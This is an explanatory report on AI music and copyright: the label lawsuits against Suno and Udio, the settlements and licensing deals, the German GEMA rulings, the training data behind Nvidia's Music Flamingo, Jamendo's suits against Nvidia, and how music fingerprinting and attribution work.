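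Rightsholders have used lawsuits to gain access to Suno's training data, make Suno admit where some of it came from, and win two judgments in Germany. Licences have brought them payments of unknown size and some control over what AI companies build. The US court hearing UMG's case against Suno has not yet decided whether a company needs permission to train a music generator.

### The 2024 lawsuits against Suno and Udio

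On 24 June 2024, UMG, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. They asked the courts to declare that Suno and Udio had infringed their copyrights, forbid further infringement and award damages, according to *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024) by the RIAA, the US record industry's trade body. The American Federation of Musicians backed the cases, and two years later it sued UMG and Warner over the licences that followed.

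The labels sued Suno over the copies it made to train its model. They did not allege that the songs it generated infringed copyright, because US copyright in a recording covers only the actual sounds on it. Anyone may imitate a recording, however closely, as long as they don't reuse its sounds, which is how Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums when someone else owned the originals. A songwriter can still object to an imitation that copies the melody or lyrics, but the labels sued over recordings.

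The labels first had to show that Suno had copied their recordings. Suno had refused to say what it trained on, calling this "confidential business information", according to UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), so the labels looked for evidence in the songs it produced. They gave it the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll that named neither Berry nor the song. Suno returned a song with the rhythm of the original chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". The labels said they got 29 outputs in the style of that song, according to 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued*.

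Suno (2024) replied that the model could have learned the tune from any of the hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" on Spotify, and that the rhythm and melody belong mostly to the composition, which two unrelated publishers control. This is a good answer to that test, but it works less well for the recognisable producer tags that, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, turned up in some outputs. A producer tag is a short spoken signature on a recording, which a band covering the song has no reason to repeat.

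What Suno wrote in the same document mattered more than the tests. It said that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably" included the labels', and that its data covered essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet. Suno said the case was "not a 'whodunnit'", and the main dispute became whether the copying was legal.

### The argument over fair use

US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The labels say all four count against Suno because its purpose is commercial, recordings are creative works at the core of copyright, Suno took their key expressive features, and its songs compete with the originals.

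Suno argues that nobody hears the copies it makes for training, that they only teach the model how music works, and that the songs it generates are new. It cites the Google Books case, in which a court allowed Google to copy whole libraries to build a searchable index. It also cites *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a game company copied Sega's code and then sold games that competed with Sega's own.

Neither case fits very well. A generated song can replace a recorded one, while an index only helps people find a book. Accolade did compete with Sega, but it copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Suno copied recordings to learn what makes them sound good, which is much closer to what copyright protects.

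The hardest issue is what counts as harm to the market. Suppose a hotel cancels the music it licenses for its lobby and plays Suno tracks instead. The labels lose money, though none of the tracks copies any particular song. The labels say such dilution counts as harm. Suno says the labels are using copyright to protect themselves from competition and trying to extend a monopoly over music.

Recent developments in the United States have favoured both rightsholders and AI developers. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The company, Ross Intelligence, had used Thomson Reuters material to build a rival legal search tool. The labels' trade body supported Thomson Reuters, but the decision does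 not bind courts in Massachusetts. Earlier that year, the US government took the view that developers can train on copyrighted work without infringing, according to *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### What UMG and Sony have gained by continuing to sue Suno

The labels' most useful court win so far is access to Suno's training data. The 2024 complaint listed 560 recordings as examples. After searching the data, UMG and Sony tried to add 61,026 more works, and in August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor told them to bring a separate case instead. They did so in September with a list of 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

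The length of the list matters because US law normally sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court could award up to $84 million for 560 recordings and up to about $9 billion for 60,202. The normal minimum for the longer list is $45 million. Suno would owe none of this if its fair-use defence succeeded.

In its answer to the labels' amended complaint, Suno (2026) also admitted taking audio from YouTube to use as training data. It used YT-DLP, a free downloading tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. The labels say Suno bypassed the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to hinder downloads. US law treats bypassing a technical protection as a separate wrong from copyright infringement, so Suno could win on fair use and still lose this claim. Suno denies acting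 unlawfully and argues that the labels have no standing to bring the claim.

In 2024, Suno described its data as music on the open internet, collected while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Downloading from YouTube could fit that description, since most videos there have no paywall, but few readers of the 2024 document would have guessed it.

On 30 October 2026, Suno asked the court to pause the newer case until the judge rules on fair use in the older one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same day, Saylor gave the parties until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the older case, so a ruling could come more than three years after the labels sued.

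Suno has grown in the meantime. It already had more than ten million users in 2024, and it raised more funding in November 2025 while UMG and Sony were suing it. One early investor had said he probably wouldn't have backed Suno if it had had label deals from the start, because it needed to build its product "without the constraints". A startup that takes this view may see a lawsuit several years later as an acceptable risk.

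### What the settlements changed

UMG settled with Udio in late October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) and Udio jointly announced new licences for recordings and compositions and a "compensatory legal settlement", but gave no amount. They promised a subscription service in 2026 where people could customise, stream and share songs, using a model trained on "authorized and licensed music". Udio's existing service would stay open in the meantime, but users' creations would have to remain inside it. Udio would also add filters and audio fingerprinting, which compares a track with a database of known recordings.

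Udio, which UMG was suing, paid UMG and redesigned its business around a product that UMG liked. This is the best evidence for Michael Nash's claim that a label can turn "defense into offense". Nash, who told Billboard that "litigation is the mother of invention", said that Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, approached UMG with a plan to change Udio's direction, and that the two sides discussed about five product ideas.

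But UMG was still developing the new service with Udio in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026), and there was no sign of a launch by early December. UMG's artists and songwriters can't receive any share of its subscription revenue until it launches.

The settlement did not end Udio's legal trouble either. Warner also made a deal with Udio, which left Sony as the only major label without one (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). In July 2026, Sony sued again over about 30,000 tracks (Mixmag, *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*). Like UMG in the Suno case, Sony filed the new suit after a judge refused to let it expand its original one.

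Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, and paying users would get a limited number of downloads, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. Warner and Suno did not disclose the money involved or whether Warner received shares.

By April 2026, UMG and Sony were seeking details of Warner's deal as part of their own case against Suno. Artists' groups face a similar problem with UMG, which hasn't published the terms of its own AI licences.

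### The walled garden

UMG and Warner disagree about whether users should be able to export AI songs. UMG's Nash wants a walled garden, where the songs stay inside the service. He argues that if users can export songs, AI companies are using artists' music and names to make songs that compete with those artists on Spotify, Apple Music and TikTok. He also doubts that artists would agree to take part in a service without this protection.

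The argument makes sense because a Suno song on Spotify can dilute the royalty pool, while a song that never leaves Udio can't. The Udio song may take up some of a fan's listening time, but a fan who keeps paying for Spotify still contributes as much to the pool.

A limit on downloads is much weaker protection. If a million subscribers could each download 100 songs a month, they could put up to 100 million songs a month on other services, far more than the 60,000 a day that Nash described. In practice, most people would upload few or none, but those who wanted to flood Spotify could open several accounts. In their September complaint, UMG and Sony cited a report by Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads to Deezer in July 2026.

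Billboard's interviewer asked Nash whether the missing walled garden was why UMG had not settled with Suno. Nash said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit, then said he would treat the question as rhetorical and answer yes. He called the walled garden "kind of a hat-hanger", which seems to mean a convenient peg for the explanation. It is probably only part of the reason, since AI Law Wiki reports that UMG and Sony had also reached an impasse with Suno over fees and equity. The two explanations are compatible, because a label would presumably want more money from a service whose songs could compete with its own.

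In the walled garden, a songwriter who wrote her own lyrics and used AI for the backing track could not release the result. She might switch to a generator that allowed downloads, and UMG would then lose both the licence fee and the protection. UMG's approach therefore works only if other services are worse, more expensive or illegal, which is one reason for it to keep suing Suno.

In July 2026, Udio adopted technology that encrypts its streams so that only approved software can play them, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). This prevents easy downloading, but a determined user can still record the audio as it plays.

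### Suno's licensed model

On 9 September 2026, Suno launched v6, a set of models it developed with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. It retired its older models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). It had kept running them for more than nine months after settling with Warner.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on music from its licensing partners and data about users' preferences, and had used no data from UMG or Sony. Suno makes two versions of each song a user requests and records which one the user prefers. It said this data did not include audio that users uploaded.

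If Brody's account is accurate, rightsholders have made a substantial gain. A company that once trained on nearly all the music it could find online now says it can make a better product from a smaller, licensed collection. That undermines the claim that developers can't build a good generator using only music they have permission to use.

It also weakens UMG's bargaining position. Suno says that v6 is better than its predecessors without UMG's catalogue, which UMG has assumed AI companies need. UMG can still seek damages for Suno's past conduct and threaten to sue over its future conduct, but it has less to offer a company that can manage without its recordings.

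UMG and Sony reject Suno's account and argue that it found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The old models could have influenced the new ones through Suno's preference data. Before v6 existed, users were presumably choosing between songs from models trained on YouTube audio, so their choices could have carried some of what those models had learned into v6. Whether that would infringe copyright is a separate and difficult question.

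Suno has licences from three music companies but still faces other disputes. The music publisher Round Hill sued Suno in August for damages that could exceed $1 billion and said it did not intend to settle. The Canadian rights society SOCAN brought a claim in September, and the Danish society Koda had brought one the previous year.

Artists have also sued over the use of their identities, which the labels may not be able to license. Houghton (2026) reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians say a licence for a recording does not give Suno the right to use the performer's identity. The plaintiffs allege that Suno's v6 still responds to their names. They say that when they asked for "Willie Colón", it produced salsa with trombones and put the late bandleader's name in the lyrics. Suno says its current models turn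 an artist's name into a general description of musical features. In November 2026 the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint, so the denial was not a ruling that their claims were valid.

### GEMA's victories in Munich

Rightsholders have had their clearest courtroom wins in Germany. GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, beat OpenAI in a case about song lyrics in the Munich Regional Court in November 2025. It beat Suno in the same court in July 2026.

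The court held in both cases that a model can "memorise" works from its training data, meaning the works remain inside it in some form. In the Suno case, fairly simple prompts repeatedly produced lyrics and melodies that were identical or very similar to the originals. The judges held Suno responsible for these outputs, rather than the users who typed the prompts. They also decided that Suno needed a licence from GEMA to train on the songs and to offer its generator, and that the text and data mining exception in German and EU law did not apply.

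Some copyright experts dispute that models memorise songs. They say a model holds only scattered statistical information, which it assembles into a song when prompted. This may be a fair description of how models work, but it doesn't help a songwriter whose melody is reproduced nearly unchanged. If a simple request reliably retrieves a song, it seems reasonable to treat the model as containing a copy.

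GEMA could make a stronger argument about Suno's output than the American labels could, because it represents the owners of compositions. An imitation of "Johnny B. Goode" may infringe the copyright in the song even if it doesn't infringe the copyright in the original recording. UMG's publishing arm also owns compositions, so it has an interest in this argument.

The judges also applied US law to the training, which took place there. They found that Suno had obtained its data illegally, including by ripping audio from streams, and that fair use did not cover the copying. The ruling is good publicity for UMG and Sony, but Judge Saylor does not have to follow a German court's reading of American law.

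The Munich Regional Court is also a court of first instance, so the losing side can normally appeal to the city's Higher Regional Court and, in some cases, then to the Federal Court of Justice. Appeal judges could reconsider what memorisation means in law and whether a German court should decide how US law applies to training in America. GEMA is also suing Suno in the United States.

### How the Nvidia deal differs

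UMG has made several AI deals without suing first. It announced an alliance with Stability AI a day after the Udio settlement, and Manatt noted that it had no lawsuit pending against Stability AI. UMG signed an agreement with Klay, an AI music company, before it settled with Udio, and later signed one with Splice, which supplies sounds and samples to producers. Billboard lists Klay and Splice among UMG's AI partners but gives no terms.

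The Nvidia partnership belongs with these deals. UMG has no known lawsuit against Nvidia for the partnership to settle, although other rightsholders have sued the company.

| AI company and label | Lawsuit by that label? | Main product | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio and UMG | Yes, settled October 2025 | Music generator for fans | Compensation of unknown size; licences for recordings and compositions; walled garden |
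| Suno and Warner | Yes, settled November 2025 | Music generator | Licensed models; limits on downloads |
| Stability AI and UMG | None pending | Generative tools for professional musicians | "Fully licensed" and "commercially safe" tools, with input from artists |
| Nvidia and UMG | None known | Model that describes music in text | Aims, research plans and promised safeguards; no mention of a licence |

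UMG's lawsuit gave it leverage over Udio that it didn't have over Nvidia. Udio risked damages and a court order to stop, so it had good reason to accept restrictions. UMG could offer Nvidia recordings, access to artists and a respectable partner in the music business, but it had no pending case to drop, and Nvidia could have walked away. This may help explain why UMG obtained specific restrictions from Udio but announced only general promises from Nvidia. It can't be the whole explanation, because UMG and Stability AI promised fully licensed tools without a lawsuit.

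A walled garden makes little sense for Music Flamingo, which produces text rather than songs that could end up on Spotify. The equivalent would be a rule against using its descriptions to train music generators, and UMG and Nvidia have not announced one.

The lower risk of competition doesn't settle whether Nvidia needs a licence. Ross Intelligence lost its fair-use case even though its product was a search tool, not a generator. But that tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own search service, whereas a written description of a song doesn't compete directly with the recording. Nvidia would therefore probably have a better fair-use argument for Music Flamingo than Suno has for its generator.

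UMG could also use its licensing deals as evidence against Suno. The harms the labels allege include lost licence fees, and a judge is more likely to take this seriously if other AI companies pay such fees. The Udio and ElevenLabs licences support that argument. The Nvidia deal would too if Nvidia is paying to train on UMG's recordings, but the companies have not said that it is.

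## Whose music trained Music Flamingo

Researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland built Music Flamingo and trained it on about three million full-length songs. In their November 2025 paper, they name the smaller public datasets they used, but they don't explain where the three million songs came from or who allowed them to copy the recordings. This matters because UMG and Nvidia plan to extend the model and have promised to respect copyright.

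Nvidia already faces a lawsuit over the music used to train some of its other audio models. Jamendo, a music platform for independent artists, sued Nvidia in June 2026 over a dataset that was free for researchers but not for companies.

### How the developers built the model

The developers started from Audio Flamingo 3, a general model for speech, everyday sounds and music that Nvidia had released in July 2025. An encoder turns a recording into numbers, 30 seconds at a time, and an adaptor converts them into a form that a language model can read (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Audio Flamingo 3*, 2025). The language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then writes the answer.

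Sung words are harder to follow than spoken ones, because instruments cover them and several people may sing at once. Ghosh and colleagues therefore gave the base model extra training on speech in many languages and on recordings of people talking over each other.

The developers then collected the three million songs. Music had been neglected in the earlier models, and the amount of it in the training data grew by only about 10% between the first and third versions of Audio Flamingo. Most public music datasets contained short clips without vocals, but the developers wanted whole songs from many cultures.

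The model also needed text to go with each song, and nobody could write millions of descriptions by hand. Software wrote them in four steps:

1. Existing music models wrote a short description of each 30-second segment.
2. Standard analysis programs estimated the beat, key and chords, and an Nvidia speech-recognition model transcribed the lyrics.
3. A language model combined all this into a caption of about 450 words on average. The developers also had a model write questions and answers about the songs.
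4. Another model checked the results and kept only the good ones.

This produced a dataset called MF-Skills, with about 3.4 million captions and 1.8 million questions. The captions sometimes show signs of automation. One training caption, generated by the language model for the French song "Californie" by Bené, includes the statement that "the full lyrics are unavailable" but still describes lyrics about champagne, diamonds and helicopters.

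Next, the developers taught the model to reason before it answers. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote about 176,000 examples of how a musician might work out an answer by listening. The example for "Head Over Heels" by Tears for Fears starts with the live drums and the guitars and concludes that the song is alternative rock, with synthesizers only adding atmosphere. Music Flamingo then checked each step against the recording, and the developers threw out examples in which more than 30% of the steps were wrong.

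The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and a program scores its answers. The model wrote five answers to each question. The program then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely. It calculated the size of each push like this:

push = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

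Suppose two of the five answers are right and score 1, and three are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets a push of +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all five are right, every score equals the average and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

A song has no single correct caption, so the program counted how many of the caption's details, such as key, tempo and genre, matched a reference list. gpt-oss-120b had compiled that list for songs that software had labelled. If the software got a song's key wrong, Music Flamingo could earn points for repeating the mistake.

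### What the model gets right and wrong

Music Flamingo beat the best competing model on most of the developers' tests, though not on all of them:

| Test | Music Flamingo | Best competitor in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| MuChoMusic (questions about music) | 74.58% correct | 52.10% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| MMAU-Pro, music section (harder questions) | 65.60% correct | 64.90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Medley-Solos-DB (naming the instrument) | 90.86% correct | 85.80% (Audio Flamingo 2) |
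| Music AVQA (questions about performances) | 73.6% correct | 76.7% (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| Chinese lyrics | 12.9% of words wrong | 53.7% (GPT-4o) |
| English lyrics | 19.6% of words wrong | 32.7% (GPT-4o) |

Music Flamingo leads by a wide margin on MuChoMusic, and reinforcement learning accounts for about five points of that lead. Its lead on MMAU-Pro is tiny, and without reinforcement learning it would have scored below Gemini. On Music AVQA, it did worse than the model it was built from. All the competitors date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how Music Flamingo compares with the best models at the end of 2026.

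The developers also compared Music Flamingo only with other models that answer questions about audio, not with specialised music software. One of their experiments suggests that such software would do better at some tasks. They tested how well a very simple program could identify a song's key from the numbers that an encoder produces. It was right 41% of the time with the encoder behind Music Flamingo, and 56% of the time with MERT, an encoder designed for music. For genre, it was right 91% of the time with Music Flamingo's encoder and 79% with MERT. The developers think this difference between key and genre arose because their encoder learned from captions, which mention a song's genre much more often than its key.

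Trained musicians compared Music Flamingo's captions of eight songs with those of three other models. They thought Music Flamingo was the best overall, and especially consistent at giving a tempo and a key. But it sometimes confused a major key with the related minor one, had trouble with Brazilian genres, and got chords wrong when it described them in detail.

The model also listed instruments that weren't there, such as a drum machine and a synthesizer bass in Annika Wells's "Jim & Pam", an acoustic song with finger snaps and hand claps. It classified Michel Teló's hit "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" as forró, dance music from north-eastern Brazil, apparently because of the accordion. The song is sertanejo universitário, a kind of Brazilian country pop. The developers noticed that a mistake about genre often led to others, because the model then described instruments typical of that genre.

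Errors like these matter for the music discovery that UMG and Nvidia have promised. If someone searched for forró and got a sertanejo hit, an actual forró musician would lose a place in the results.

### Where the three million songs came from

Ghosh and colleagues list the public music datasets they used, with the hours of audio in each. The hours add up to about 46,000, counting some collections more than once. They leave the hours blank for MF-Skills, which has three million songs. If those songs average four minutes, they total 200,000 hours. On that estimate, the developers have named the source of less than a fifth of the music.

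The ethics statement in Music Flamingo doesn't settle whose music was used. It says the work relied on "publicly available datasets and/or content licensed for research use", which could mean public datasets, licensed songs or a mix of both. It later says the work used "only public research datasets", which excludes licensed content.

Most of the songs probably didn't come from public datasets, because the developers say they built MF-Skills to make up for the lack of full-length songs in those datasets. For example, their 109,000 captions for Music4All, one of the public datasets, cover only 910 hours of music, or 30 seconds each.

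A dataset can also be public even though the recordings it covers are not free to copy. The Million Song Dataset, which accounts for most of the hours on the developers' list, contains information about songs but no audio, so anyone who wants to train on the sound has to get it elsewhere. Nvidia uses "open source" loosely. In the model card (the technical description that accompanies a model) for the base model, *Audio Flamingo 3*, Nvidia says it trained the model "entirely on open-source audio data". One of the datasets it lists is YouTube-8M, a Google collection of labelled YouTube videos. Most people who post a video on YouTube have not given companies permission to train on it.

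The Music Flamingo paper contains one clue about where the three million songs came from. Each example song has an 11-character code next to its title, in the format of a YouTube video ID. The developers may have downloaded the songs from YouTube or used a dataset that someone else had built that way. They could also have got the recordings elsewhere and used the codes only as labels. They don't explain the codes, which are a reason to ask where the songs came from but don't prove it. If the developers did download them from YouTube, Nvidia could face the same kind of claim that UMG and Sony have brought against Suno for bypassing YouTube's protection against downloads.

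The examples also help to check the claim that the songs were UMG's. "Head Over Heels" came out in 1985 on Mercury, a label UMG now owns, so the developers probably trained on at least one UMG recording. But they also used a song by Red Velvet, a K-pop group signed to SM Entertainment, and one by the indie-rock band Aimless Crusade. MF-Skills looks like a broad sample of the world's music that includes some of UMG's, and the developers never describe it as UMG's catalogue.

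The confusion is understandable, because several similar numbers are in circulation:

- Two million is the number of songs that Music Business Worldwide gave in its report on the partnership. It matches no count of songs in the paper. The closest figure there is the 1.8 million questions.
- Three million is the developers' own count of the songs in MF-Skills. By coincidence, UMG's catalogue also contains a little over three million recordings.
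- Four million appears in the paper's introduction as the number of training "samples", which are captions and questions about songs, so one song can account for several. It is also roughly the number of compositions that UMG controls.
- 5.2 million is the total number of captions and questions that the developers give later in the paper.

### The research-only licence

Anyone can download Music Flamingo, but its model card limits it to "non-commercial research purposes only". Ghosh and colleagues apply the same limit to a newer version, 2601, which can process 20 minutes of audio instead of 10. Nvidia has also continued the wider series with *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), which covers speech and other sounds as well as music.

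A streaming service therefore can't simply download the model and use it to recommend songs to paying customers. Nvidia could give UMG different terms for its own model, but it can't change the terms on which it received the training data, and those may limit what it can offer. Goel and colleagues explain that they released Audio Flamingo 3 for research use only, because of "the licensing and scope of the training data".

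Suppose a musician lets researchers use a song on the condition that nobody makes money from it. A university that trains a model on the song and publishes the results has kept to that condition. If a company then uses the model in a paid search service, the musician has a reasonable complaint, even though nobody has copied the song again. The partnership would turn a research model into a product, which is what such conditions are meant to prevent.

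### The defence that the model only writes text

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on recordings may reproduce protected music, but point out that theirs produces only text. A caption can't replace a song, but this defence has two weaknesses.

Copyright protects lyrics. Music Flamingo transcribes them, and many of its training captions quote a song's chorus. The newer version's model card includes a sample request for "a structured lyric sheet". The developers seem aware of the risk, because they promise guidance on filtering out long passages of lyrics. Transcribing a song that the user has supplied is less worrying than reproducing lyrics recalled from training, which got OpenAI into trouble in Munich. But in either case, a service that displayed full transcripts would normally need the publishers' permission.

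The developers acknowledge that the text can also help others make music. A company with three million songs and no descriptions could use Music Flamingo to caption them all, then train a generator on the recordings and captions.

Researchers already share data between models that describe music and models that generate it. Music Flamingo was trained partly on MusicCaps, a set of captions that Google researchers made for their music generator MusicLM, and on MusicBench, which came from work on another generator, Mustango. Nvidia has its own generator, Fugatto, which it unveiled in November 2024. Fugatto is older than Music Flamingo, so its original version can't have been trained on Music Flamingo's captions, but a successor could be.

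If Nvidia did this, its position on fair use would be much closer to Suno's. A court would have less reason to treat the captions as harmless if their main use was to help produce songs that compete with the originals. The defence is sound only if Nvidia uses the model solely as a search tool.

### Jamendo's lawsuits

Jamendo belongs to Winamp, a Belgian company best known for its media player. Around 2019, Jamendo worked with researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona on a dataset called MTG-Jamendo. It contains more than 55,000 full tracks, tagged by genre, instrument and mood. Researchers could download it for free, but commercial use required Jamendo's written permission.

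Six months before UMG announced its partnership with Nvidia, Jamendo publicly accused Nvidia of using the dataset to train Fugatto. Jamendo had offered Nvidia a licence to cover past use of 51,000 tracks, but they did not reach an agreement, according to Llama Group's *Jamendo Reaffirms Commitment to Legal Action Over Unauthorized Use of Its Music* (2025). UMG could easily have known about the dispute when it praised Nvidia's leadership on responsible AI.

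On 22 June 2026, Jamendo sued Nvidia in a federal court in California over Fugatto and Audio Flamingo. It wants the court to forbid further infringement and award at least €17.8 million (about $20.3 million), Music Business Worldwide reported. That comes to about €320 per track. The complaint has six counts, which are set out in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA hit with 8th copyright suit*:

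1. Infringement of the copyright in the selection and arrangement of the dataset.
2. Infringement of the copyrights in the songs and recordings.
3. Breach of the Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that in this case forbids commercial use.
4. Breach of Jamendo's terms of use.
5. Unjust enrichment.
6. Unfair competition under California law.

The first count is the most important, according to Music Business Worldwide. US law protects a collection as a "compilation" if its author selected or arranged the contents with some creativity. In 1991, the Supreme Court decided that the white pages of a phone book didn't qualify, because putting names in alphabetical order isn't creative enough. Jamendo argues that choosing and tagging 55,000 tracks took more creativity. It registered the dataset with the US Copyright Office five days before it sued.

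This claim suits Jamendo because it doesn't depend on who owns each song. The artists chose the licences for their own tracks, and some Creative Commons licences allow commercial use, so Nvidia may have been free to use some tracks and not others. But US law counts a compilation as one work for statutory damages, which limits them to $150,000 for the whole dataset. This may be why Jamendo asks first for its actual losses and Nvidia's profits. Any money for the compilation would go to Jamendo, and the musicians would get a share only if Jamendo gave them one.

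According to the complaint, Nvidia has described its training data as "exclusively comprised of open source data". When Jamendo sent it an invoice, Nvidia replied that the two companies had never had a contract. That is a reasonable response to an invoice, but it is less helpful in a copyright case. To rely on the public licence, Nvidia has to respect its conditions. Otherwise, it needs another justification for copying the tracks, such as fair use.

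A lot will depend on whether training a model counts as commercial use. Nvidia can point out that it offers models such as Audio Flamingo 3 only for research, but Jamendo can answer that research by the world's most valuable company serves its business. The UMG partnership supports Jamendo's argument because Nvidia is preparing to turn a model from the same family into a commercial product.

Jamendo is pursuing a separate claim of about €16 million against Nvidia's Belgian subsidiary, based on the unpaid invoice. On 11 June 2026, a court in Ghent rejected Nvidia's procedural objections and ruled that it could hear the case. The court has not yet considered whether Nvidia owes anything, and will hold a hearing on 24 June 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian company sues Nvidia for training AI on its music catalog* (2026).

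It is unclear whether Music Flamingo was trained on any of Jamendo's music, and neither lawsuit is known to target the model. *Audio Flamingo* (2024), the paper on the first model in the series, cites the Jamendo dataset. Goel and colleagues do not list it among the training datasets for Audio Flamingo 3, nor do Ghosh and colleagues for Music Flamingo. Audio Flamingo 3 has a different encoder and language model from the first version, so what that version had learned did not carry over.

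Jamendo's tracks could still have entered the training data indirectly. Goel and colleagues reused about 4.3 million questions from an earlier dataset, and refer readers to *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) for the sources. They also used the Audio Flamingo 2 model to write some of the descriptions used to train the new encoder. Some of the three million songs in MF-Skills could also be on Jamendo.

Jamendo's lawsuit is the eighth copyright suit against Nvidia over AI training, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases. Book authors had already sued Nvidia over its language models, and YouTube creators have accused it of scraping their videos to train Cosmos, its video model. None of these cases is about Music Flamingo, but the YouTube cases would become very relevant if the songs in MF-Skills turned out to come from YouTube.

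### What a licence from UMG could and could not fix

UMG could give Nvidia permission to train on its recordings from now on. It could also agree not to sue over any that Nvidia has already used, such as "Head Over Heels", much as it settled its past claims against Udio. If UMG's publishing arm joined, the agreement could also cover lyrics and melodies. The partnership contract may already include all of these terms.

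But UMG can't waive other owners' claims over the copying of their music. It has no say over Red Velvet's recordings, Jamendo's dataset or an unsigned band's songs. Even for its own recordings, it may need another publisher's agreement to license the composition. It also can't lift the research-only conditions on data Nvidia got from others. If Nvidia trained the existing model further on UMG's whole catalogue, with every right licensed, the model would still retain what it learned from the original three million songs.

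A cleaner solution would be to train a new model only on music with documented permission. UMG has about as many recordings as there are songs in MF-Skills, so its catalogue could match the dataset's size, though perhaps not its variety. Nvidia would also have to replace the Audio Flamingo 3 base, or at least the parts trained on research-only data. The cost should not be a serious obstacle. The developers trained Music Flamingo on 128 A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and Nvidia has far more computing power than that. Suno, a much smaller company, says it has already rebuilt its music generator from scratch using licensed music.

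Nvidia and its university partners could also publish a list of the three million songs, with the source of each recording and the permission they had to use it. They presumably have most of this information, since their paper gives the artist and title of every example. UMG has a good reason to ask for the list, because Grainge promised in October 2025 to consider only models "trained responsibly". The list would also let other musicians find out whether Nvidia had used their songs.

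## Attribution and payment: whether music can be traced to its sources

Software can reliably recognise a copied recording, and it can often find a song that sounds like another. But it can't yet measure each training song's contribution to a new AI-generated track well enough to divide royalties. UMG and Nvidia promised "proper attribution" without saying which of these they meant.

Suppose a listener asks a music generator for a disco song and gets one whose chorus closely follows a 1970s hit. Attribution could mean naming the people who wrote and performed the hit, detecting that the chorus copies it, or estimating how much each song in the training data, including the hit, shaped the result. A company that only displayed the names could still say it had ensured attribution.

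Recordings and compositions have separate identification codes, and a service must link them to credit the songwriters as well as the performers. Music Flamingo would search for existing songs, so a streaming service could already identify each recording it recommended and show whatever credits it held.

### Detecting copied music

Audio fingerprinting, the method behind song-recognition apps such as Shazam, works roughly like this:

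1. Software turns a recording into a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment.
2. It keeps only the strongest peaks, which tend to survive noise and compression.
3. It combines pairs of nearby peaks into short codes called hashes.
4. It looks up the hashes in a database of known recordings. If many of them match the same recording, with the same timing, the software reports a match.

YouTube's Content ID system uses fingerprinting to find copyrighted music in uploaded videos and directs revenue from those videos to the copyright owners (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, *Computational Copyright*, 2023).

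Fingerprinting works much less well on a new performance, because a cover version has different peaks even if every note is the same. It would probably miss Suno's imitation of "Johnny B. Goode", and it might also miss the AI-generated covers that the folk musician Murphy Campbell found on Spotify in January 2026. Someone had made them from her YouTube videos and uploaded them under her name. She reported them for weeks, but the same songs kept reappearing, according to Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*.

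Learned embeddings can help identify covers. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train it to give related clips similar lists. Software measures the similarity of two lists by the angle between them. If a song had the embedding (1, 0), a cover at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.8, and an unrelated song at (0, 1) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

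UMG and Sony Music have chosen this approach to detect infringement in AI music. In September 2025, SoundPatrol, a research lab founded by the media executive Michael Ovitz and Walter De Brouwer of Stanford University, announced that it would work with both companies. SoundPatrol's law firm, Foley (2025), says that hashes are good for quickly looking up known recordings, while embeddings can also identify covers, remixes and "generative-AI derivatives". SoundPatrol claims that its model is "a step change from existing detection methods", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Sony Music partner with new platform*.

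A match of this kind helps music publishers more than labels, because US copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations.

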